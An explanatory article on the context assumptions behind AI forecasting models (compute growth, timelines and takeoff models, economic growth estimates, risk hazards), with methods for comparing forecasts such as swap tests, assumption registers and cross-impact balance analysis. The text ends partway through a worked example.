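# Shared background assumptions across several models of AI futures

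## What context assumptions are and which AI models depend on them

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) rest on models, which are simplified accounts of how one quantity drives another. Some are systems of equations that run on a computer, and others are just the picture a well-informed person has in mind when answering a survey. Researchers use them to estimate when AI will reach some level of ability, how fast it will improve from there, what it will do to the economy and how much harm it could cause. No model covers the whole world, so whoever builds one has to take some statements about the world outside it as given, such as that companies will keep buying chips or that no government will forbid them to. These statements are the model's *context assumptions*.

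Weimer-Jehle, Buchgeister and colleagues (2016) observed in *Context scenarios and their usage for the construction of socio-technical energy scenarios* that the results of energy models depend on assumptions about the future of the surrounding society, a problem they called "context uncertainty". A model of the power grid may correctly calculate the cheapest mix of plants, but its results can still be misleading if its builders guessed wrong about population or politics. AI forecasters face the same problem, and AI may also change the social conditions that their models assume.

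### Context, structure, parameters and scenarios

Growth in computing investment makes a good example, because most AI forecasts lean on it somewhere. Companies train and run AI on specialised chips in large data centres, and people in the field call this computing capacity *compute*. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) contains a model small enough to take apart. It forecasts the *time horizon* of AI systems, a measure from the testing organisation METR: the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that an AI completes half the time. In the model, the time horizon depends on compute and on the quality of algorithms, and algorithms improve as companies spend compute on experiments. Between 2019 and 2025 both compute and the time horizon grew at steady exponential rates. Put together, these give

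g_H = k × g_C

where g_H is the growth rate of the time horizon, g_C is the growth rate of compute, and k is a constant. If compute grows at half its usual rate, the time horizon takes twice as long to double.

The value of g_C is a context assumption. The forecaster has to get it from outside the equation, which doesn't determine whether investors will keep paying for data centres. The proportional form of the equation is a *structural assumption*, a choice about how a model works, such as which quantities it contains and how one affects another. This choice is contestable, as the note acknowledges, because it rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without needing more chips. The constant k is a *parameter*, a number the modeller sets within a given structure, in this case by fitting the equation to past data.

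A *scenario* is a described future that someone uses as an input without predicting it. In one such scenario, companies carry out their current building plans until 2028, then lenders pull back and compute growth halves. A scenario usually fixes several context assumptions together. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, projected the number of very large AI models through 2030 under a "conservative" and an "aggressive" scenario, each defined by three inputs, including investment. A model run under a scenario produces a *conditional forecast*, which is a forecast of what will happen if the scenario comes true.

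Context assumptions and parameters are easy to confuse because both are usually numbers. A rough test is whether the number would mean anything without the model. Spending on data centres in 2028 would, but the constant k, which exists only inside the equation, would not. This test works in most cases, though some parameters, such as how much progress a given amount of research produces, also describe something in the world.

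A single number in a context assumption can combine several claims. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a widely read 2025 scenario, put the growth of the leading AI company's compute at 3.4-fold a year. It got this figure by multiplying 2.25-fold annual growth in the world's stock of AI compute by 1.5-fold annual growth in the share that the leading company uses. A reader could accept one factor and reject the other, because the stock depends on chip factories and the share depends on how concentrated the industry becomes. An assumption that "compute stays on trend" is also incomplete unless it specifies the trend, since published series measure different things. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the compute that developers use to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026),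 in *The Epoch Brief*, report that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives two reasons to expect this trend to slow: investors unsure of their returns will commit money in steps and wait to see how each product does, and bigger projects take longer to finish. Additions to capacity had not slowed as of November 2026, but a forecast for 2032 has to include an assumption about the years in between.

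### The models

Timelines models estimate when AI will reach a milestone, and takeoff models estimate how fast it improves afterwards. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, then used projections of spending, chip prices and algorithms to estimate when that training would become affordable. The median was 2050. Most later models also use Cotra's measure, *effective compute*, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Tom Davidson's 2023 model added a feedback loop in which AI takes over some AI research tasks, which speeds up research and helps automate the remaining tasks sooner. Its inputs included the effective compute needed to automate every task and the gap between automating 20% and 100% of them. Its outputs were dates and speeds, with AI that can do almost everything arriving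 around 2040. The model assumes that spending accelerates once enough major actors "wake up" to what AI is worth, but does not model companies' reasons for investing.

The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project (the group behind AI 2027) released in December 2025, belongs to the same family. Users enter projections of the leading company's compute and human staff. The AI Futures Project explained to a reader that growth in both slows in the later years of the projection. The model then produces probability distributions for the dates of a series of milestones. The first is the *automated coder*, an AI so useful for coding that a leading company would rather give up its human software engineers than the AI. The later milestones depend mainly on how good AI becomes at choosing which experiments to run. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) published their own forecasts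 in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, adjusting the model's output by judgement. Their median dates for the automated coder were January 2030, November 2027 and January 2029 respectively, a range of more than two years even though all three used the same model.

Economic models take AI's abilities, or the factors that produce them, as inputs and calculate growth, wages or output. The most elaborate is the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which Epoch AI set out in *GATE* (2025). In this model, investment buys chips and research, which raise effective compute and so automate more work tasks. Automation raises world output, which pays for more investment. The model assumes a social planner who divides output between consumption, ordinary capital and AI to maximize the value of a representative household's consumption over time. According to Epoch AI's documentation, the inputs users supply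 include a human workforce that grows at a fixed rate and the returns to research. The model then calculates world output, consumption, the size of the largest training run and the share of tasks that AI performs. Epoch AI describes these results as conditional forecasts, not as its own view of the future.

Task-based growth estimates are much simpler. An economist multiplies the share of work tasks that AI will affect by the saving on each task, then converts the result into a productivity gain. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* cites one such estimate, by Briggs and Kodnani of Goldman Sachs, of roughly 1.5 percentage points of extra labour-productivity growth a year. Estimates in the wider economic literature vary enormously. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) contrasts the economist Daron Acemoglu's figure, a gain of under 2% in US output over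 ten years, with claims that the world economy could grow by more than 30% in a single year. A task-based estimate also needs an outside figure for how quickly firms adopt AI, and that figure is open to dispute under present conditions. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found that adoption was growing rapidly but most firms still used AI lightly or not at all.

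Quantitative risk models estimate the chance of disaster for a given path of AI development. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses two hazards. A *state hazard* accumulates with each month that a model of a given capability is in use, and a *step hazard* with each unit of capability gained, because nobody yet knows the properties of a stronger model. In the companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, capability runs from 0 at the automated coder to 1 at AI that outdoes top human experts at virtually everything. If both hazards stayed constant, at s per month and r per unit, a takeoff of T months would accumulate a total hazard of sT + r. Doubling T would double the first term and leave the second unchanged, before counting any safety research done in the extra time. The total therefore depends considerably on T, which both papers take from the AI Futures Project as 18 months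 at full speed. "Full speed" adds a further context assumption, that the lab divides its compute as usual and there is no regulation.

Expert panels and surveys take a question as input and produce dates or probabilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, discusses a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. For full automation of labour, which also requires the economy to put the machines to work, it was 2116. Asking about the same milestone in a different way can move the answer by ten to fifteen years. Both the model and the context are in the respondent's head. Unless the question specifies a level of investment or a state of regulation, each respondent assumes their own, and nobody else sees what they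 assumed.

### One model's context is another model's result

A quantity is *exogenous* to a model if the user supplies it, and *endogenous* if the model calculates it. The same quantity can be exogenous in one model and endogenous in another.

| Quantity | Exogenous in | Endogenous in |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in computing | Cotra's model, the AI Futures Model, the risk models | GATE |
| Length of the takeoff | the risk models | Davidson's model, the AI Futures Model |
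| Share of work tasks AI performs | task-based growth estimates | Davidson's model, GATE |
| New regulation | all of these | none of these |

Investment is the clearest example of a quantity that one model takes as an input and another calculates. In one of Epoch AI's earlier timelines models, an interactive forecast of transformative AI, the user adjusts projected investment. In GATE, the planner's choices determine it, and Epoch AI introduced the model partly to help answer how much investment AI will attract.

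GATE replaces a context assumption about investment with a structural one. In the model, a single planner sets investment with everyone's consumption in mind, whereas real AI companies compete with one another and cannot capture all the benefit of what they build. The *GATE* paper acknowledges that this may misdescribe the pace of progress. It also distinguishes uncertainty about parameters, which a modeller can explore by trying other values, from structural simplifications, which trying other values cannot fix.

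Some quantities are neither exogenous nor endogenous because the model leaves them out. GATE, for instance, does not model training data. Its users in effect assume that data will not run short, and the paper warns that this omission could make its dates for automation too early. These assumptions are the hardest to spot because the model has no input for them.

### Technology, economics and institutions

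Context assumptions about AI fall roughly into technology, economics and institutions. Technological assumptions include how fast chips become more efficient and how much usable training data is available. The main economic assumptions are how much is invested in computing and how quickly firms adopt AI. Institutional assumptions cover whether governments introduce new regulation, and whether several companies race each other or one project pulls ahead. The categories are interdependent. For example, a strict licensing law would deter some investors, so a forecaster who changes the institutional assumption should probably revisit the economic one.

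Institutional assumptions are perhaps the ones that readers of a forecast are most likely to miss. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) wrote that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". In the same post they urged the industry to pause or slow down. Their date therefore assumes that the slowdown they want doesn't happen, and anyone who wants to know what will actually happen has to judge separately whether they and others will succeed in bringing it about. The August update had a similar condition, that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Until then, the forecasters had not settled this condition among themselves.

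### Why two forecasts are hard to compare

A reader comparing two forecasts usually cannot tell whether the forecasters disagree about AI or have made different assumptions about the rest of the world. Suppose two forecasters both believe that some milestone needs 10,000 times today's effective compute. One assumes that effective compute will grow tenfold a year and forecasts the milestone in four years. The other expects investment to weaken, assumes growth of a little over threefold a year, and forecasts it in eight. They agree about AI and differ only in what they expect of investment. Forecasts can also match when the views behind them differ. A forecaster who thinks a 1,000-fold increase is enough and assumes the slower growth will say six years, and so will one who thinks a million-fold increase is needed and assumes the faster growth.

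Sarma and colleagues attribute much of the apparent disagreement between forecasts to differing definitions. Some people forecast a technical capability, while others forecast its use in the economy or the transformation of society. Readers can at least check how a question is worded, but forecasters often don't state what they assume about the world.

Context assumptions go unstated partly because specialists debate the open questions in their own field and rely on conventions their colleagues share for the rest. An AI researcher can devote a whole paper to how capability grows with compute and simply assume that spending on compute will keep rising. An economist is more interested in the flow of money and may represent technology as a single number. *GATE* addresses both habits. It describes the engineering behind AI progress for economists, and for AI researchers it includes economic factors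 such as investment that responds to returns and the rising cost of expanding capacity quickly.

In reviews that Epoch AI published, researchers from different fields described the model differently. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, called it a "mathematical AI takeoff model" and compared it with Davidson's. Golub, an economist, described it as a framework "linking AI and investments at a macro level". Forecasts within economics also leave topics out. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) includes a draft table that compares growth forecasts, with columns for growth, labour's share of income, employment, compute and the benefit to consumers. The Goldman Sachs row has figures for growth and compute, but labour's share and consumer benefit are marked "not discussed".

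Professional habit does not fully explain these disagreements, though. Sarma and colleagues note that substantial disagreement remains even when definitions and information are the same, and that people with similar training who work in the same organisations with the same data often reach very different conclusions about when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be.

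## How to find models that assume different worlds

Anyone measuring how much two forecasters disagree about AI must first check that both are describing the same world. Two models are *consistent* if one possible world could satisfy the context assumptions of both, and if their terms and dates mean the same thing. Consistent models can still give different answers, and both can be wrong. For example, two forecasts that assume uninterrupted growth in chip supply are consistent even if a war stops chip production next year.

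The direct way to check whether two models assume different worlds is to put their assumptions in one list and look for entries that can't both be true. This is harder when assumptions are unwritten. A builder who wrote nothing about regulation has usually assumed that the rules will stay as they are, but the list won't show a conflict with any other model's assumptions about regulation. That model will seem consistent both with one that assumes an international treaty on AI and with one that assumes no treaty, even though those two contradict each other. Anyone who collects forecasts for comparison therefore has to check every pair.

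Models fail to match in four main ways. They can depend on different conditions, define their milestones differently, use inputs from different dates, or hold constant a quantity that another model shows must change. AI forecasting has a documented case of each.

### Different conditions

The AI Futures Project found that its own forecasters had assumed different conditions. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues admitted that they had not made clear what their dates meant. A date could mean when a milestone would actually appear, or when it would appear if only technology held it back. Their supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, such as government intervention. In practice they "hadn't thought much about this", and some of them had explicitly excluded such slowdowns.

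A forecast that assumes no slowdown can differ by years from one that allows for it. Halstead's August forecast for the automated coder had its median in January 2029, with a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, all assuming development at full technical speed. Suppose a reader accepts those numbers but also sees a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to push the milestone past 2035. The reader's own median is then the date at which Halstead's probability reaches 71%, because 0.7 × 0.71 is about 0.5. Linear interpolation between the 2030 and 2035 figures puts that date near the end of 2032, almost four years after Halstead's median, even though the two agree on how fast AI would progress without a slowdown.

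The forecasters made their forecasts conditional on full technical speed because they thought this was more informative than estimating how likely various degrees of slowdown were.

The November update from Lifland and colleagues keeps a similar condition, but its wording, "no substantial deliberate slowdown", is looser if read literally. A credit crunch that stopped data-centre construction would arguably break the August condition, since developers could technically have gone faster, but it would not break the November one, because nobody would have chosen the slowdown. They may well have meant the same thing both times, but a chart showing both forecasts should mark the change in wording.

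### Different milestones

The November update also changed the headline milestone from the automated coder to the *superhuman AI researcher*, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. Kokotajlo's forecast for the superhuman AI researcher moved considerably earlier. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds of it arriving before 2029, and in November all the forecasters expected it in 2027. A reader who compared only the headlines would conclude that Kokotajlo had barely moved, because Kokotajlo's August median for the automated coder was November 2027.

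Small differences in a definition are easier to overlook. Lifland had earlier forecast a "superhuman coder", a milestone similar to the automated coder but somewhat stronger. An analyst who combined the two series of forecasts would record a small shift towards earlier dates that came from the change in definition.

Economic forecasts have the same problem with their outputs. *Total factor productivity* (TFP) is the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain, while labour productivity is output per worker or per hour. The OECD study *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024) estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US TFP growth over a decade, and 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth in the same scenarios. Acemoglu's much lower estimate of 0.07 points refers to TFP, so comparing it with the OECD's 0.9 instead of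 its 0.6 exaggerates the disagreement by more than half.

### Inputs from different dates

Davidson's takeoff model, in which automated research speeds up further progress, is a good example because someone later reran it with newer inputs. The original version gave a date of around 2040. It assumed that AI would need about 10^36 operations of effective compute to perform every task, and in its interactive version effective compute grew about 2.5-fold a year.

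An update using data on AI systems from late 2024 made two changes to the inputs. One raised the growth of effective compute to about 12-fold a year, based on Epoch AI's findings that the computation in training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year and that algorithms were becoming three times as efficient each year. This change alone moved the projected date of full automation from 2040 to late 2034.

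The update's other change was to assume that late-2024 systems could already automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson's central estimate was that going from 1% of tasks to 100% takes a millionfold increase in effective compute, so the estimate for current systems also determines how much compute full automation is expected to require. That requirement fell to about 2 × 10^32 operations, one 5,000th of the original figure. This change alone moved the date to 2032, and both changes together moved it to late 2028. The update then assumed that compute growth would slow from 2025 because training would become too expensive, which gave a mean of about 2030. Its conservative scenario gave 2035 and its aggressive one 2026.

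Faster compute growth by itself explains only about half of the decade between 2040 and 2030. But the growth rate still matters a lot. The update put current systems at about 10^27 operations, so reaching the new requirement takes a 200,000-fold increase. That would take 13 years at 2.5-fold growth a year and 5 years at 12-fold, not counting any speedup of research by AI.

The 2.5% figure is uncertain. The update gives 1% to 10% as the plausible range and says that evidence for it was hard to find. The update's scenarios also rely on spreadsheets that leave out most of Davidson's feedback loops, so comparing 2040 with 2030 does not isolate the effect of the new inputs.

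Inputs now go out of date much faster than that. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) came out three months after the project released its model. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The main reason was that METR's time horizons were growing faster than the forecasters had assumed. New data led Kokotajlo to shorten the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to shorten it to 4.5. Some of Kokotajlo's shift came from a change of judgement about the time horizon an automated coder would need at 80% reliability, which Kokotajlo lowered from three years to one.

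A recently published forecast can also use old inputs. Halstead noted in the August 2026 forecast that the model's input series had not changed since December 2025, though Halstead's own expectations for AI investment had risen since then.

### A quantity that one model holds still

Acemoglu's productivity estimate puts the share of AI-exposed tasks for which using AI would be cost-effective at 23%. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, trace this figure to a study by Svanberg and colleagues, who compared the costs and benefits of computer vision for US firms at the prices of the time. Using 23% for a whole decade amounts to assuming that AI will not get any cheaper.

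Svanberg and colleagues projected the share of exposed tasks that would be cost-effective to automate with AI under several rates of cost decline, and Aghion and Bunel used those projections. Computing costs had recently fallen by about 22% a year. If that continues, costs drop to about a twelfth of their starting level in ten years, and the share reaches around 50%. If costs halve every year, it reaches about 80%. Aghion and Bunel chose 50% for their main estimate, because energy costs and diminishing returns keep prices from falling as fast as chips improve. They also suspected that computer vision was a poor guide to generative AI, which had been advancing faster.

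Investment is a bigger quantity of the same kind. GATE calculates it, while most timelines models hold it to an outside projection. But showing that a quantity should vary does not establish what its value should be. According to Potlogea and Ho, GATE's optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, when a commitment of $500 billion was considered enormous. They suggest several explanations for the gap, including fear of regulation and of punitive taxes, but say they can't identify the main one. A forecaster who replaced an outside projection with GATE's figure would be exchanging an assumption that might be too rigid for a result that was far too high.

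### The swap test

Once an analyst has found that two models use different inputs, it remains to work out how much of the difference in their results comes from those inputs. The *swap test* does this by running model A with B's inputs and model B with A's. If a and b are the two sets of inputs, then A(a) and B(b) are the published results, and the analyst also calculates A(b) and B(a). The difference between the published results splits into two parts:

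A(a) − B(b) = [A(a) − A(b)] + [A(b) − B(b)]

Running model A with both sets of inputs gives A(a) − A(b), which measures the effect of the difference in inputs. The rest of the total, A(b) − B(b), measures the effect of the difference in structure, because both models use the same inputs. Using B(a) instead of A(b) splits the same total another way, and the two splits may disagree because an input that matters a lot in one model may hardly matter in the other. If they do, it is more accurate to report a range for each part.

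Task-based growth estimates are simple enough to do this by hand. Aghion and Bunel write out Acemoglu's version in four terms:

gain in TFP over ten years = exposed share of GDP × share of exposed tasks where AI pays × saving in labour costs × labour's share of costs

With Acemoglu's numbers, this is 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57. AI affects 4.6% of the economy and lowers costs there by about 15%, for a total of 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Aghion and Bunel kept the formula and labour's share but chose the other three terms from their own reading of the evidence. The table replaces Acemoglu's inputs with theirs one at a time.

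| Inputs | Exposed share | Share where AI pays | Labour saving | Labour's share | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 0.199 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| + Aghion and Bunel's exposed share | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| + their share where AI pays | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| + their labour saving | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

The results differ almost tenfold, and swapping the inputs removes the whole difference. The exposed share contributes a factor of 3.0, the profitable share 2.2 and the labour saving 1.5.

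The whole difference comes from inputs, but only the profitable share involves a context assumption in the strict sense. It depends on how fast computing gets cheaper. The exposed shares, which are the largest factor in the table, differ because they are defined differently. Acemoglu's counts the tasks that language models could speed up, while the 60% comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require. The labour saving depends on which experiments to trust. Aghion and Bunel included one on programmers that Acemoglu left out because its task was too narrow. Using the lowest and highest values they found for each term, Aghion and Bunel get a full range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year.

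The OECD estimate is harder to reduce to Acemoglu's, because Filippucci and colleagues calculate gains for each sector and then add two effects that the four-term formula lacks. The first is that cheaper output from one sector lowers costs in the sectors that buy from it, which raises the total. The second, called the Baumol effect, is that sectors AI barely improves come to make up a larger share of the economy, which lowers the total. Both effects would remain if an analyst put Acemoglu's inputs into the OECD model, and any difference they made would come from the model's structure.

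The analyst would also have to translate some of the inputs. The OECD model depends on how quickly firms adopt AI, but Acemoglu's formula has no adoption rate, only a share of tasks where adoption would be profitable. The OECD scenarios also differ from each other in more than context. Workers and capital move freely between sectors in two of them and can't move at all in the other three. Comparing scenarios across these groups mixes a change in AI with a change in how the economy works.

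Nearly all of the difference between GATE and Acemoglu's formula is structural. In GATE's default run, growth can exceed 20% a year by the time AI can perform 30% of tasks. Putting 30% into Acemoglu's formula as the affected share, with the same cost saving, gives less than half a percentage point a year, or only 1.7 points if AI did that work for free. The formula counts savings on work that people already do, and it is an approximation that suits small changes. In GATE, the economy can keep building more AI workers, which can keep adding output.

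Potlogea and Ho themselves consider GATE's default growth figures far too aggressive. When they turned on three optional settings that slow growth, which account for underinvestment in research, uncertain investors and workers who can't change tasks, growth was still 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated. More experiments on how much time AI saves a customer-service worker will not settle this kind of disagreement. The reverse swap, putting Acemoglu's 4.6% into GATE, is impossible because GATE calculates the share of tasks that AI performs instead of taking it as an input.

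Sometimes neither swap is possible. Aghion and Bunel made a second estimate by analogy with earlier technologies. Annual labour productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points in Europe as electricity spread in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points in the United States with computers and the internet after 1995. They took these figures as the likely range for AI. The only real input to this method is the choice of precedent, so it has no exposed share or cost saving to swap.

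### Newer growth estimates

The 2024 estimates show how the mechanism works, but they rely on experiments with AI systems from 2022 and 2023. Later estimates are mostly higher, and the swap test helps explain why.

Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses Acemoglu's framework and counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. On this definition, 40% of labour income is exposed, almost twice Acemoglu's share, and productivity is projected to be 1.5% higher by 2035. This gain is close to what Acemoglu's formula gives if only the exposed share doubles, although the paper also re-estimates the cost savings.

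The OECD economists have also raised their figures. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) extended the method to the G7 countries under slow, medium and fast adoption, and projected an extra 0.4 to 1.3 points of labour productivity growth a year in the countries most exposed to AI. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, modelled 65 US industries and found that AI could add up to 0.9 points a year to TFP growth. Most of the gap between this figure and Acemoglu's 0.07 must come from the share of the economy that AI affects and from the structure of the OECD model. Newer experiments also find larger savings on each task, but these explain little of the gap. Filippucci, Gal and Schief reviewed seven studies in the paper's *Supplemental Appendix* and found an average gain of 37%, compared with Acemoglu's 27%. Putting 37% into Acemoglu's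 formula raises his result only to 0.10 points.

An estimate that Anthropic published in January 2026 differs from Acemoglu's for another reason, which is that it uses much larger speedups. *AI Economics* (2026) finds that the two estimates cover nearly the same share of the wage bill, 18 to 19% for Acemoglu and 18 to 20% for Anthropic. The match is partly a coincidence, because Acemoglu counted tasks that AI could do in principle and Anthropic counted tasks that people bring to its model Claude. The early experiments found that workers finished tasks 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast with AI, while Anthropic's analysis of conversations from late 2025 found 9 to 12 times. Anthropic also made no adjustment for the share of tasks where AI is cost-effective, reasoning that people who already use Claude for a task must find it worthwhile.

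These two changes are enough to explain the result. A tenfold speedup saves 90% of the time, and leaving out the profitability term is the same as setting it to 1. With an exposed share of 0.19, Acemoglu's formula then gives 0.19 × 1 × 0.90 × 0.57, or about 1.0 point of TFP growth a year. Dropping labour's share (0.57) converts this to 1.7 points of labour productivity growth, close to Anthropic's headline figure of 1.8.

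Anthropic's reasoning about cost makes sense for the tasks people bring to Claude now, but people probably start with the tasks where AI helps most. When Anthropic's analysts accounted for tasks Claude fails at and for bottlenecks elsewhere in a job, their estimate fell to between 0.7 and 1.2 points.

### Keeping an assumption register

Modellers can avoid much of the work of tracing a disagreement back to its inputs if they write down their assumptions as they go. They can do this in an *assumption register*, a table that lists each assumption with its value, the evidence for it, how confident the modeller is, who is responsible for it, and what event should prompt a review.

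*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar proposal from a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The workshop dealt with models of catastrophic misuse and loss of control, which depend on assumptions about how often attackers try a given method, how much skill each step demands, how well defences work, and how much AI helps. Modellers usually set these assumptions when they build the model, and any of them may later stop being true. The participants wanted a system that records the assumptions behind every parameter, along with their evidence and confidence levels. Whoever maintains the model could then see which assumptions new information had put in doubt.

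An owner is necessary because someone has to notice the information. Jackson and colleagues point out that monitoring depends on who can see the relevant data, such as incident databases or logs of how attackers use AI models, and who has the mandate and resources to act on it. A register for some of this section's assumptions might look like this, with illustrative confidence levels, owners and review events.

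| Assumption | Value | Evidence | Confidence | Owner | Event that triggers a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No substantial deliberate slowdown | True throughout | None: a stipulated condition | Not applicable | Lead forecaster | A law or agreement that limits training |
| Growth of effective compute | 12-fold a year | Epoch AI's trends, as of late 2024 | Medium | Compute analyst | A leading company cuts its building plans |
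| Exposed tasks where AI pays, after ten years | 50% | Computer-vision study; 22% annual fall in computing costs | Low | Economist | A cost study of language models |
| Speed of AI progress at Anthropic | Twice the historical rate | METR's estimate, November 2026 | Low: 1.3 to 3 times is plausible | Takeoff modeller | A new measurement outside that range |

The register should include conditions, even though nobody has to believe them. If the AI Futures Project's forecasters had filled in the top row separately a year earlier, they would have discovered their disagreement then. Dating the evidence also shows which inputs are out of date.

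Workshop participants did not agree on how often modellers should update their models, but they generally agreed that updates should be prompted by substantive changes in the evidence rather than by a calendar alone. Their examples were the release of a much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack, a new capability evaluation and the failure of a core assumption. On a fixed schedule, modellers react too late when AI is moving quickly and spend effort rechecking everything when little has changed.

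The AI Futures Project's experience in 2026 supports them. In April it planned to publish quarterly updates, but other work delayed the second-quarter update until mid-August. On November 5 METR published its estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues worked out that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. In August even their most aggressive distribution had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. They published a new forecast within five days and warned that they might have made modelling errors in their hurry.

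But event triggers miss slow changes. The AI Futures Project didn't learn from any single event that its investment series had become too low. A periodic check would catch that, so it makes sense to use both.

A trigger works best if its wording leaves little room for argument. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises one of the more precise examples, from Anthropic's safety policy. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the acceleration is plausibly due to AI and not to extra compute or other inputs. Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. On November 6, Cotra interpreted METR's report to mean that Anthropic had already crossed it. Four days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities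 filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and not on what it had observed. People could therefore disagree about whether the event had happened even though the threshold included a number, and the word "expects" allowed Anthropic to declare the threshold met without settling that question.

Another problem with registers for risk models is that some entries are dangerous to publish. The workshop's participants thought that outsiders would often learn more from a model's structure than from its raw parameter values, and that the values were more sensitive. But a swap test needs the values. If two groups modelling the same cyberattack published only how their models work, nobody else could tell whether different inputs explain their different results. Participants favoured sharing such details only with trusted technical bodies, and such a body could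 run the swap and publish only the split.

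## How to build a set of assumptions that fit together

An assumption register can have good evidence in every row and still describe a world that could not exist, because different specialists usually fill in the rows separately. Suppose a compute analyst adopts AI 2027's figure of 3.4-fold annual growth in the leading company's compute, while a policy analyst expects strict chip limits to hold growth in the world's stock of AI compute to 1.3-fold a year. Both numbers can be defended separately, but together they imply that the leading company's share of the stock grows 2.6-fold a year, so a company that started with a fifth of the world's compute would need 137% of it two years later.

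Most conflicts are less absolute than this. Strict regulation and fast business adoption of AI could coexist for a while, and whether that would last depends on the rest of the scenario. Experts can talk through one such pair, but not every combination. Salo, Tosoni and colleagues point out in *Using cross-impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment* that ten factors with five outcomes each produce almost 10 million combinations, while scenario studies that rely on experts usually develop four to eight scenarios. Traditionally, a group picks those few by discussion.

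Weimer-Jehle and colleagues proposed a more systematic way to supply energy models with assumptions about society. Analysts first build "context scenarios", each a complete set of assumptions that support one another, then run the model with each set. They usually build these scenarios with *cross-impact balance analysis*, which dates from 2001.

### Cross-impact balance analysis

Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, sets out the procedure, which needs no mathematics beyond addition.

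1. List the factors that matter. Most studies use 10 to 20.
2. List the possible states of each factor, usually two to four.
3. Have experts score how strongly each state directly promotes or hinders each state of every other factor. The usual scale runs from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes), and 0 means no influence.
4. Choose one state for each factor, which gives a candidate scenario. For every state of every factor, add up the scores it receives from the chosen states of the other factors.
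5. Keep the scenario only if the chosen state has the highest sum in every factor. A tie for highest is enough.

If C_ij(a, b) is the score that state a of factor i gives to state b of factor j, and z_i is the state chosen for factor i, a scenario passes when

Σ_i C_ij(z_i, z_j) ≥ Σ_i C_ij(z_i, l)

for every factor j and every alternative state l. Software can check every combination when there aren't too many, and it can search for passing ones when there are.

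Experts score only direct influences, because adding up the scores reveals the indirect ones. In Weimer-Jehle's example, five acquaintances can each agree, disagree or be indifferent about a public question. Only 2 of the 243 combinations are consistent. Two of the acquaintances, Tom and Ray, hold the same opinion in both, although neither directly influences the other.

Practitioners call a scenario "consistent" if its factors keep one another stable, so that nothing within the scenario would cause any of them to change. This test is stricter than asking whether such a world could exist.

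### An example with chips, regulation and adoption

The scores below are invented. Each row gives the influence of one state on the states in the columns.

| | Chips ample | Chips tight | Regulation light | Regulation strict | Adoption fast | Adoption slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips ample | – | – | −1 | +1 | +2 | −2 |
| Chips tight | – | – | +1 | −1 | −2 | +2 |
| Regulation light | +1 | −1 | – | – | +1 | −1 |
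| Regulation strict | −2 | +2 | – | – | −1 | +1 |
| Adoption fast | +1 | −1 | +2 | −2 | – | – |
| Adoption slow | −1 | +1 | −2 | +2 | – | – |

The rough reasoning behind the scores is that strict regulation hinders an ample chip supply because it includes export limits and licences for data centres. Ample chips make AI cheap, which speeds up adoption, but they also lead to more powerful systems that worry governments a little. Businesses that have adopted AI pay for more chip factories and lobby against limits.

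Now take two candidate scenarios and add up the scores.

| Scenario | Chip supply | Regulation | Adoption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ample, light, fast | ample: +1 + 1 = +2; tight: −1 − 1 = −2 | light: −1 + 2 = +1; strict: +1 − 2 = −1 | fast: +2 + 1 = +3; slow: −2 − 1 = −3 | Passes |
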